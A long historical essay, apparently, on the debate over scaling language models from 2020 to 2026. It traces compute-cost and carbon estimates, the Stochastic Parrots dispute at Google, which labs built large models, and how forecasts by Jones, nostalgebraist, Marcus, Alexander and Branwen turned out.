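*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, July 2020) made the most systematic version of the cost argument. It began by explaining why deep learning should need so much computation. In a simulation, 10 of 1,000 possible factors determined an outcome. A model given only those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A model given all 1,000 needed 1,500, or 175 if it had a penalty for using unnecessary factors. A third model was given an expert's choice of factors, nine right and one wrong. It did well at first, then levelled off, and with more data the flexible model with the penalty overtook it. Sutton had described the same pattern in the history of AI, but Thompson's group emphasised how much computation the flexible model needs.

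According to theory, halving the error takes at least four times the data, and at least sixteen times the compute if the network has to grow in step with the data.

To find out what happens in practice, Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. Many papers gave no details of their computation. For the rest, the group estimated it either from the operations in one pass through the network or from the number of processors, their speed and the running time. They then plotted error against compute on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line. For ImageNet the slope was −0.11, which means that compute rises as about the ninth power of performance:

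$$2^{9} \approx 500$$

Halving the error on ImageNet would therefore take about 500 times the compute. If prices stayed the same, a $1 million experiment would become a $500 million one. The estimate is very uncertain, since the group's 95% range for the exponent, from 7 to 13.9, gives a multiple between about 130 and 15,000. Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable, and that researchers would need much more efficient methods, within deep learning or outside it.

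Their line for ImageNet was steeper than the one Kaplan and colleagues had published for language six months earlier. The language line implied that halving the loss would take a million times as much compute, yet OpenAI treated it as a reason to build GPT-3. The groups disagreed about how much an improvement was worth, and neither set of measurements could resolve that disagreement.

The extrapolation had weaknesses. It compared models that different teams had built for different reasons, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet scores. When the group accounted for better algorithms, it found that three years of progress improved results as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better methods alone would halve the error in about eight years, though the group doubted that the figure applied to the best systems. The group also counted the cost separately for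 each benchmark, whereas OpenAI could train GPT-3 once and use it for dozens of tasks.

### Google's correction

In April 2021 a group led by David Patterson at Google revised the most quoted energy figure, the estimate for the automated search. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* found that the estimate was 18.7 times too high in energy for an average organisation, and 88 times too high in emissions for an efficient one such as Google. These corrections reduce the original 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide to about 33,500 and 7,100 pounds respectively. The lower figure is less than the emissions from four of the flights in the table.

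The error came from assuming that Google had run the search on the large transformer, when it had used much smaller models. The search had run for 979 million training steps, and a full training run took 300,000, so Strubell and colleagues counted it as 3,263 complete trainings of the large transformer at 84 hours each. Readers could have suspected the error from their paper, which estimated the cost of the same search at only $44,055 to $146,848 on Google's TPU chips, using the training time for a smaller transformer. But Google had not published how much power its chips drew, so outsiders had to guess.

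Patterson's group also objected to attributing the energy used in the whole search to one model. Developers run such a search once for a type of problem and then reuse the design. Using this design in Google's chatbot Meena saved about 15 times the energy that the search had consumed. The correction came from Google, which had an interest in the answer but also had the records. It did not address the figures for BERT and the six-month project, or the complaint about who could afford to take part.

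### Stochastic parrots

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had meanwhile been watching colleagues react to OpenAI. Bender told Quanta Magazine that Gebru saw people around her constantly pushing to build something bigger and thought it was her job to ask what could go wrong. Gebru messaged Bender on Twitter to ask for papers on the downsides of ever larger language models. They ended up writing one with several colleagues, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", which appeared in March 2021.

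Bender, Gebru and colleagues first discussed environmental harm, citing the estimate of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, which Google had not yet corrected. They asked who would be harmed and gave the example of people in the Maldives, who may lose their country to the sea even though nobody was building large models in their language.

Their next concern was that a collection of training text from the web can be huge without being varied. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links posted on Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that two-thirds of American users were men and most were under 30. Filters can make this worse, because deleting every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities also deletes pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves. When a collection is too large to document, nobody can say what a model has learned from it.

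"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" took its title from its argument about meaning. The paper described a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, as A does with the octopus's messages, and so they may trust text that no one is accountable for. Extremists could also use such a model to produce propaganda cheaply. The paper recommended that developers weigh the costs and risks before building a model, collect no more text than they can document, and put more effort into research that does not depend on larger models.

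Bender, Gebru and colleagues predicted that a larger model of the same kind would still not understand language, and that chasing leaderboard scores would lead research away from understanding. A model that reasoned well about unfamiliar problems would be evidence against these predictions, at least for anyone who judges understanding by behaviour.

Gains in ability can't settle whether developers may train on text they have not examined, or leave the burdens with people who get little of the benefit, because these are questions about conduct. Greater ability strengthens some of the objections, since a more fluent model writes better propaganda. It also brings larger benefits, and someone could reasonably argue that these outweigh the harm. That would answer the critics' overall judgment without showing that they were wrong about the harm. Other evidence can show that. Patterson's correction,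 for example, weakened the environmental objection by showing that one of its main figures was far too high.

### The dispute at Google

The paper became famous before it was published. In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if she got no answer, she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

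Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had not met the company's standard for publication. He said it ignored too much relevant work, including research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Dean later co-authored Patterson's correction, and he had a point about the energy figure, though outsiders could not have checked it in 2020. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru and had worked on the paper, the published version of which lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

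The quarrel made it difficult for language researchers to agree with only part of the paper. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that she welcomed some of its points, and that this was the year the field began to worry about having neglected all but the top five languages. But she disliked that the whole community "kind of organized themselves for and against the paper", and she left Twitter because watching people she respected attack one another was so stressful. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw her research adviser on one side and professors she admired elsewhere on the other, and did not know which side to join. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, regularly read both sides. He found that anyone who wanted their research to last more than two or three years had to pick one, because the choice determined how they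 looked at a problem.

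## 2020 and 2021: which other organisations followed, and which held back

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen guessed that most large technology companies would not try to build something like GPT-3, and he thought an "arms race" unlikely. Google Brain and DeepMind, both owned by Google's parent company, had the hardware, money and people, but he thought they did not believe in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. He considered Google Brain too practical for such an expensive speculation, and he expected DeepMind to keep inventing the parts of a brain one at a time.

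On 26 October 2020 he added a note that, counting only dense models, nobody had come near GPT-3 in the five months since its release. No later model had exceeded even the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced in February.

Branwen worked for none of these companies, so he inferred their beliefs from their publications and their researchers' posts on Twitter. This evidence may have been incomplete, because a laboratory can train a large model without telling anyone.

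### The models in order

| Announced | Model | Builder | Parameters | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Dense |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | Dense |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | Dense |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Dense |
| June 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion | Sparse |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | 1.6 trillion | Sparse |
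| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | Dense |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | Dense |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | Dense |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1.75 trillion | Sparse |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | Dense |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, a Chinese server maker | 245 billion | Dense |
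| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Dense |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 billion | Dense |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Dense |
| December 2021 | GLaM | Google | 1.2 trillion | Sparse |

The trillion-parameter models were not the furthest ahead, despite having the most parameters. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models*, the paper on Gopher, reports that the Switch Transformer took less compute than Gopher despite having about six times as many parameters. Branwen left sparse models out of his count for a similar reason. He compared them to a few hundred shallow models glued together, and doubted that they learned what a dense model of the same nominal size would.

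Eleven months passed before anyone announced a dense model larger than GPT-3, but by the end of 2021 there were at least seven. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training Gopher took about 5,800 petaflop/s-days and Megatron-Turing NLG about 9,900, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. So several organisations had matched OpenAI, but none had used three times as much compute. Branwen's doubts about an arms race held up reasonably well for those nineteen months, though his account of who believed what did not.

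### DeepMind's unannounced model

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's TPU chips. Preparation must have started earlier, because the team had to collect the text, write the training code and simulate ways of dividing the model among the chips. DeepMind was therefore committed to a model larger than GPT-3 at about the time Branwen noted that nobody had one. It kept Gopher private for a year. After May 2021, when the model had been finished for months, Branwen was still writing that no one at the relevant corporations truly believed in scaling. In 2022 he accepted that DeepMind had changed course "fairly quickly", in a comment under the forum post *Are we in an AI overhang?*

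Branwen's claims about DeepMind were better supported for the period before GPT-3. The laboratory was known for programs that learned to play games, and it drew heavily on neuroscience. Branwen cited Agent57, a 2020 system that combined many separate techniques to play 57 Atari games. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program that won DeepMind a major competition while Gopher was training, also relied on a network designed specially for its task.

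Building Gopher did not mean that DeepMind had accepted the strong scaling hypothesis, since the Gopher team described safety as a central motivation. People will need to explain subtle wishes to machines, and machines will need to explain their behaviour to people. Some proposals for supervising advanced systems also use language to break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check, and these need a model that can follow an argument. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the team, had co-written one such proposal at OpenAI.

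The results also gave DeepMind reasons for caution. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks for which the team had comparable scores, but the gains were uneven. On multiple-choice questions in American high-school history, it scored 78.9%, compared with 52.9% for the best earlier language model. On high-school mathematics, it scored 23.7%, below the earlier best of 28.1% and no better than guessing among four answers. The team suggested that facts are easier than mathematics to learn from text prediction, but said reasoning might still emerge in a larger model.

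They called their reliance on large transformers "likely a transitory stage". DeepMind (2021) announced Gopher together with a paper on the risks of language models and another on a more efficient design. That design searches a store of text while making predictions, and matched GPT-3's language modelling with 7 billion parameters and less than a tenth of the training compute. DeepMind had decided to spend heavily on scale but was still looking for better algorithms, an approach consistent with the weak scaling hypothesis.

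### Google built the models and kept them in

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer and the mixture-of-experts layer, was one of the strongest advocates of large language models at Google. He joined Daniel De Freitas, who had started a chatbot in the 20% of working time that Google let employees spend on their own projects. Google gave De Freitas few staff, so he recruited colleagues to help in their own 20% time.

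In January 2020, Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. The team compared many versions and found that those with lower perplexity also got better ratings from people, who judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. This was direct evidence, four months before GPT-3, that lower perplexity could bring improvements users would notice, though only for casual conversation.

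Shazeer then wrote a memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. That account comes from International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which repeats a Wall Street Journal report based on people familiar with the memo. Executives refused to release Meena, citing concerns about safety and fairness. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.

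The executives' worry had a technical basis. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on Meena's successor, found that making the model larger improved its conversation but did much less for safety and factual accuracy, the problems that were holding up the release. The team therefore paid people to label replies against a list of safety objectives, and fine-tuned the model on the labels to detect and remove unsafe replies.

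Google still considered LaMDA important enough to present at its annual developers' conference in May 2021. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called this a sign of LaMDA's "strategic importance" in a tweet that the institute reproduced. She wrote that teams spend months preparing such announcements, so the plan was in place when Google fired Gebru. This is plausible but not certain, since the conference came more than five months after Gebru's departure.

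Google's published research leaned toward sparse models. GShard translated 100 languages into English, which fits Branwen's guess that Google Brain worked on such models in the hope of using them in Google Translate. Google also had good reason to care about the cost of each answer, because it handles billions of queries a day. In October 2021 Jeff Dean criticised existing models as dense and inefficient, and proposed a single system that would use only the parts relevant to each task. Two months later, GLaM beat GPT-3 across 29 language tasks with about a third of the training compute.

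In 2022 Branwen still called the sparse models a distraction, but by then Google had also trained a dense model with 137 billion parameters and presented it on stage. He correctly saw that Google Brain thought about practical use, but he mistook this for a lack of belief in scale.

### Microsoft and Facebook

Microsoft could follow OpenAI into large models by paying it. Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, and in September 2020 it bought an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology. Its executive Kevin Scott argued publicly for large models on commercial grounds, saying that a company could train one model and use it in many products.

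Microsoft researchers were meanwhile solving the problem of how to train models too large for one processor's memory. Their ZeRO software splits a model and the records needed to train it among many processors, whereas earlier methods stored a full copy on each. DeepMind used the same idea to train Gopher, along with a method from Nvidia's Megatron project. Gopher and its training records took up 2.5 terabytes, while each processor core had 16 gigabytes of memory. Publishing these methods made it easier for other organisations to train large models, which was in Nvidia's interest because it sold the chips. Microsoft and Nvidia then combined their software to train Megatron-Turing NLG.

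Among Facebook's leaders, Pesenti had publicly expressed doubts about the cost of larger experiments, and LeCun about language models as a route to general intelligence. The models Facebook built were consistent with both opinions. It released a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters in April 2020. In December 2021 its researchers described a sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters, but the largest dense model in that study had 13 billion. Facebook did not release a dense model of GPT-3's size until May 2022.

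Branwen found this puzzling, because the company was also buying a lot of hardware and doing audio and video work that depended on scale. He guessed, without inside knowledge, that enthusiasts there felt discouraged from proposing explicit scaling research. A simpler explanation may be that the people who set the budget spent it in line with the views they had stated.

### Huawei, Naver, Beijing and AI21

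In 2020 Branwen was unsure whether Chinese companies would pursue scaling. He saw more interest in general intelligence and less hostility to the idea there than in the West, but thought that easy money for surveillance and online shopping drew effort away from it. The Chinese company Huawei was later the first to announce a dense model larger than GPT-3, and the South Korean internet company Naver was the second.

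Naver and Huawei had reasons to build large language models that did not depend on the scaling hypothesis. GPT-3 worked best in English, so a company whose customers wrote in Korean or Chinese could not rely on OpenAI. Naver installed a supercomputer in October 2020 and trained HyperCLOVA on text that was 97% Korean. Huawei trained PanGu-α on its own chips with its own software when American export controls had cut it off from foreign chipmakers, so the model also served to advertise its hardware.

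When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed institute, presented Wu Dao 2.0, its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that the way to artificial general intelligence was through big models and big computers. This was close to the strong scaling hypothesis, and few Western research directors would have said it in public in 2021.

These announcements are better evidence of willingness to spend than of ability. Huawei trained its largest model on far less text than OpenAI used for GPT-3, and reported most of its test results for versions with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Naver's technical paper was mostly about a version with 82 billion parameters. Looking back in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen called the samples he had seen from PanGu and Wu Dao "generally underwhelming" and suspected that much Chinese work on sparse models was worthless. He admitted that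 the language barrier and company secrecy had made it very hard to judge.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, shows that an organisation could build a large model without believing that scale alone was enough. Its founders argued, much as Marcus did, that neural networks would have to be combined with symbolic reasoning. They still built Jurassic-1, which had 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3, and sold access to it.

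### EleutherAI and Anthropic

Branwen thought that OpenAI's competitors lacked only "the courage of their convictions", which money and GPUs could not supply. EleutherAI had the conviction but lacked the money and GPUs. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, including Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and give it away. Leahy argued that people studying the safety of large models needed to be able to examine one, and that companies would build such models whether or not volunteers did.

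EleutherAI had no budget for computing and depended on donated machines, including chips that Google lent to researchers. Its first large product was therefore a dataset. The Pile, released at the end of 2020, combined 22 sources of English text, including books, scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, into about 825 gigabytes. In June 2021 members of the group released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. The full GPT-3 was 29 times larger, and the group could not train a model of that size.

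The dataset travelled further than the models. Microsoft and Nvidia used parts of it to train Megatron-Turing NLG, and DeepMind tested Gopher on it.

Anthropic's founders already believed in scaling and had experience with it. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and his sister Daniela founded the company with several colleagues. They included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws; Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper; and Jack Clark, who had written about Baidu's curves in 2017. In a 2023 interview, Amodei said that while building GPT-2 and GPT-3 the group had come to believe that models would keep improving with more compute, with almost no end in sight. He said they had also come to believe that scale was not enough by itself, and that someone had to work on making the models safe.

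The people who left OpenAI over its direction, then, were among the firmest believers in scaling. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and in December published experiments on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Amodei gave his explanation two years later, when he headed a company that sold large models, but the founders' earlier papers support the first half of it.

### Jones's hundredfold argument

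EleutherAI could not afford to train a model the size of GPT-3, but Google could have afforded hundreds. In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that Google and its rivals were about to spend on that scale. He defined an overhang as a period in which people could build a transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised that it is possible. He feared that GPT-3 had just made people realise it, and would trigger projects 100 times larger "with timelines measured in months".

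He based his case on a comparison of budgets. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. A model with 100 times the compute would cost about $500 million at the same prices. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, whose product was much further from market.

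Prices could also fall. A graphics processor of the kind used for the $5 million estimate cost $10,000 and performed 30 trillion operations per second. Spread over a year, that comes to

$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{0.03 \times 365} \approx \$900 \text{ per petaflop/s-day}$$

which Jones rounded to $1,000. With a cheap gaming card, counting its faster circuits for neural networks, the figure was about $25. He did not expect anyone to reach that price, but thought it a useful lower limit.

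He then looked for obstacles to the jump other than money. Books alone would supply the 10 trillion words he thought a model 1,000 times larger would need. Running such a model would cost about $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer. He was less sure about wiring together 500,000 processors, which he considered an entirely different challenge from wiring together 500. He also noted that several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust Nvidia's supply. Kaplan and colleagues had predicted a breakdown at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, which worried him more than it seemed to worry his readers.

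One reader asked why Google had not already done this, given that it had invented the transformer and its managers were not stupid. Branwen answered that the managers did not believe in scaling. Others thought Google might be right. GPT-3 probably cost much more to run than the program that completed sentences in Gmail, and it was not clear what else Google would do with it. Few people at Google could approve spending $15 million, and one of them would have to believe there was a market. Jones replied that even if there was a 30% chance that Google was right, it would be mad not to bet a billion dollars on the other 70%.

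That reply assumes that whoever built the model first would keep the profits. But Jones himself had noted that nothing like a drug patent protects a trained model, so competition could drive the profit toward zero if several companies built one. A cautious executive could have accepted all his arithmetic and still preferred to let another company build the first model.

Nine months later another reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that his post had been "shrill" and regretted not making more exact predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months of the original post, but that did not happen in 2021 either. He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as strongly as he had, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety, as he had done.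 He still thought the money was there, but persuading the people who controlled it was much harder than he had expected. He added that he was "not unhappy about this".

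## 2022 to 2026: how the predictions of both sides turned out

Jones feared in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that someone would build a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 within months. OpenAI released GPT-4 nearly three years later, in March 2023, and Patel (2023) described it in *Will scaling work?* as a hundredfold increase in scale. By then, people on both sides had made written predictions about what larger models would or would not do, and a few had bet money on them.

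### nostalgebraist's forecast

The most detailed forecast from a doubter came from nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He wrote the essay in July 2021 and published it that November as an unfinished draft, warning that he no longer endorsed all of it. He thought that anyone who expected language models to reach general intelligence needed four claims:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
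2. It could fall all the way to the floor set by the unpredictability of text.
3. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities, since predicting every text would require it to write a mathematics textbook or imitate a debate between leading economists.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

He accepted the first three and rejected the last. The scaling curves mattered a great deal if ten times more compute made a model noticeably smarter, but not if that took a hundred successive tenfold increases. The abilities people cared about might also depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

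The usual evidence for the fourth claim was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought few-shot prompting was too poor a test to establish this. A larger model can score higher because it does the task better or because it is better at guessing which task the tester has in mind. Fine-tuning shows a model what to do, much as food at the end of a maze does for a mouse. Fine-tuned BERT-Large had roughly matched GPT-3's few-shot scores at a five-hundredth of the size. He wrote that no one knew whether GPT-3 was much more capable than its scores suggested or the extra size had added very little. He corrected this before publishing, noting that researchers had described P-tuning that March. The method made GPT-style models competitive with BERTs of similar size on SuperGLUE, although he knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

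He predicted that larger models would automate all the routine language work that people could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. He expected them to remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little to come of it.

### What models could do by late 2026

The forecast about routine work was accurate, but the one about reasoning was wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published a version of the proof that a computer can check. A month earlier, its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, by showing that the equations of fluid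 flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

Progress on longer practical tasks was also fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported lengths of up to 27 hours for the best public models on its new, mostly software tasks. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025. *The Epoch Brief* reported the same month that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The score was five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend.

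nostalgebraist could still defend part of his claim. He held that even GPT-2 often wrote text that sounded like the product of reasoning, so a later success might count as a more reliable version of an old ability. That defence makes the forecast very hard to disprove, and nobody could have coaxed a proof of a 1991 conjecture out of GPT-2 by rewording the prompt. A better defence is that he was writing about larger language models, while the systems of 2026 had also gained from other kinds of training.

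### The old failures, tried again

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, by then writing the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried some of Marcus's old prompts on the latest version of GPT-3. *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) starts with nine that GPT-2 had failed. By his count, GPT-3 got between five and seven of them right. It gave the correct totals of three trophies and four cookies, and gave Greek as the language of someone from Mykonos. Alexander also tried a similar prompt for each one, to check that OpenAI hadn't simply added Marcus's examples to the training data.

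Alexander thought some of the remaining errors were reasonable continuations. The model's output was Spanish when the prompt had a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, state which language they spoke fluently, and someone who bothers to state this probably doesn't mean English. When he asked for the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the output was English. He credited the new version with four and a half of the six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In its answers, the legs were removed from the dining table and the clothes were at the dry cleaner's.

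Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied within days by rerunning nearly their whole set.

| | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| GPT-3, June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A rise of five points on 80 prompts could easily be due to chance. Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. For example, GPT-3 correctly said in 2020 that six frogs, less two, plus three, makes seven, but in 2022 it said five. The objection is sound because the 2020 model had often succeeded on one attempt at a prompt and failed on another, so rerunning its failures on the same model would have produced some correct answers.

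Their tally also understates some of the progress because they graded strictly. They agreed that the answers were much less bizarre and the errors subtler. For example, they marked an answer about a diner without a spoon as a failure only because it suggested eating the soup with a fork. Other failures were real, as when the model was told that anyone who reached Gloucester had gone too far north, then advised a walker in Gloucester to continue north.

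Alexander credited size with the improvement in his title and called the new model bigger. Davis and Marcus said they tested text-davinci-002, one of a family of models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alexander had apparently used the same model, since the answer he got about the lawyer in a bathing suit began almost word for word like theirs. The retest therefore could not isolate the effect of size.

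The forum post *gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained it on Marcus's examples, which were famous by then. Another had reworded a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third pointed out that the web pages containing the examples mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying them would not have helped.

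In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* because he expected the same. They disagreed about what such failures meant. Marcus thought they came from a weakness that would persist even if later models handled particular prompts correctly. One commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested a fair test of this, which was to build a benchmark from a whole class of problems that should stay hard and see whether successive models keep failing it.

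The octopus paper's claim that simple addition lay beyond any pure language model had already failed in 2020. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the argument went wrong because a learner can look for the simplest theory that explains the messages it sees, which for sums is addition. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who predicted the movements of the planets before they understood them. The octopus cannot experiment on the islands, but Kepler also relied largely on observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. Guerzhoy cites a study in which very small transformers learned to add, so in this case the critics had underestimated the method more than the effect of scale.

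Later successes cannot settle the paper's other test cases. One was whether a model could answer questions about photographs after seeing only text and unlabelled pictures, but developers now train models on pictures with captions. The question about the bear has no single right answer, because the advice for a grizzly differs from the advice for a black bear. GPT-2's suggestion to take a stick and punch the bear was poor advice for either.

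### Alexander's bet on pictures

Alexander had reopened the argument because of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt specified the fox. He expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader, Vitor, replied that they arose because the system lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving them properly might require general intelligence.

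They bet $100. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one picture was correct in every detail. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports the interim results.

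| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern Branwen |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the bet after three months. His readers objected, and Surge's professional labellers ruled that the llama's bell was unclear and the red basketball too orange. GPT-4o later got all five prompts right on the first try, so Alexander won the bet but was wrong about it taking only a few months. GPT-4o still failed a longer prompt that also asked for a newspaper headline and a raven with a key in its mouth.

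Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the models had mastered putting parts together correctly. He argued that developers could have trained on the five prompts, or on pictures like them, because the prompts had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row.

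Marcus's objection is good against Alexander's broad claim about mastery but weaker against the narrower claim the bet tested, that a specific failure does not reveal a permanent limit. Marcus also made a new forecast that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, a date that has not come yet.

### The supply of text

In 2020 nostalgebraist had doubted that there was enough text for scaling to go much beyond GPT-3. Patel wrote out a later version of the argument at the end of 2023, as a debate between an invented Skeptic and Believer. The Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out the following year. Extrapolating the scaling curves, he thought that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 operations of training compute. With six operations per parameter per token, and Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, compute C and tokens D are related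 by

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^{2}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{10^{35}}{0.3}} \approx 6 \times 10^{17}$$

The Skeptic put the supply at about 100,000 times less than that, which would be some 6 trillion tokens. He warned that people hear "five orders of magnitude" and imagine a few clever tricks will close the gap.

Developers did not run out of training text as early as predicted. Epoch AI had estimated in 2022 that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. In April 2024 Meta announced Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. That year Epoch AI revised its estimate and predicted that developers would be using all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

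The estimate of how much text a capable model needs was much further off. Using Patel's hundredfold figure, 10^35 operations is about 3 billion times the compute of GPT-4, and OpenAI's models were proving new theorems long before anyone could afford that much. The doubters were right that human text was limited. The Skeptic had allowed that models might also learn from problems they attempted themselves, but he saw no evidence that this would work. It did work for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers and a model can then learn from its successes without new human text.

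### Branwen's forecasts

Branwen made his predictions in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 and in a second essay in May 2022. He later added notes to the second essay on what had happened. Some verdicts in the table are his own and are labeled as such.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks such as WinoGrande would fall by 10 trillion parameters | 2020 | Right in direction; the size is impossible to check |
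| GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race | 2020 | Held until late 2022, then failed |
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly | 2022 | Wrong, and his "most important wrong prediction" |
| Neural networks would take over work on tables of data | 2022 | Largely right (his verdict) |
| The largest vision models would resist adversarial examples | 2022 | Unproven; researchers dropped the question (his verdict) |
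| Models would keep learning after release | 2022 | Not used in practice by 2025 (his verdict) |
| Automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance | 2022 | Right |

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. GPT-3 scored about 78% when given examples in its prompt. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4, compared with about 94% for people. That is progress toward the forecast, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, and the leading companies have mostly kept their models' sizes secret since.

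The arms race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Branwen writes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be. Google's chief executive ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and build a rival. This ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model for chat, games and robotics that Branwen had expected to be the next major development. Marcus estimates that by February 2025 investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scaling would produce general intelligence.

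Branwen's predictions about the models were more accurate than his predictions about people. Some other believers overestimated how fast the models would grow. In 2020 Alexander had expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, as Vitor later reminded him. Google's PaLM, the largest dense model announced by then, had 540 billion.

### How much came from larger pretraining

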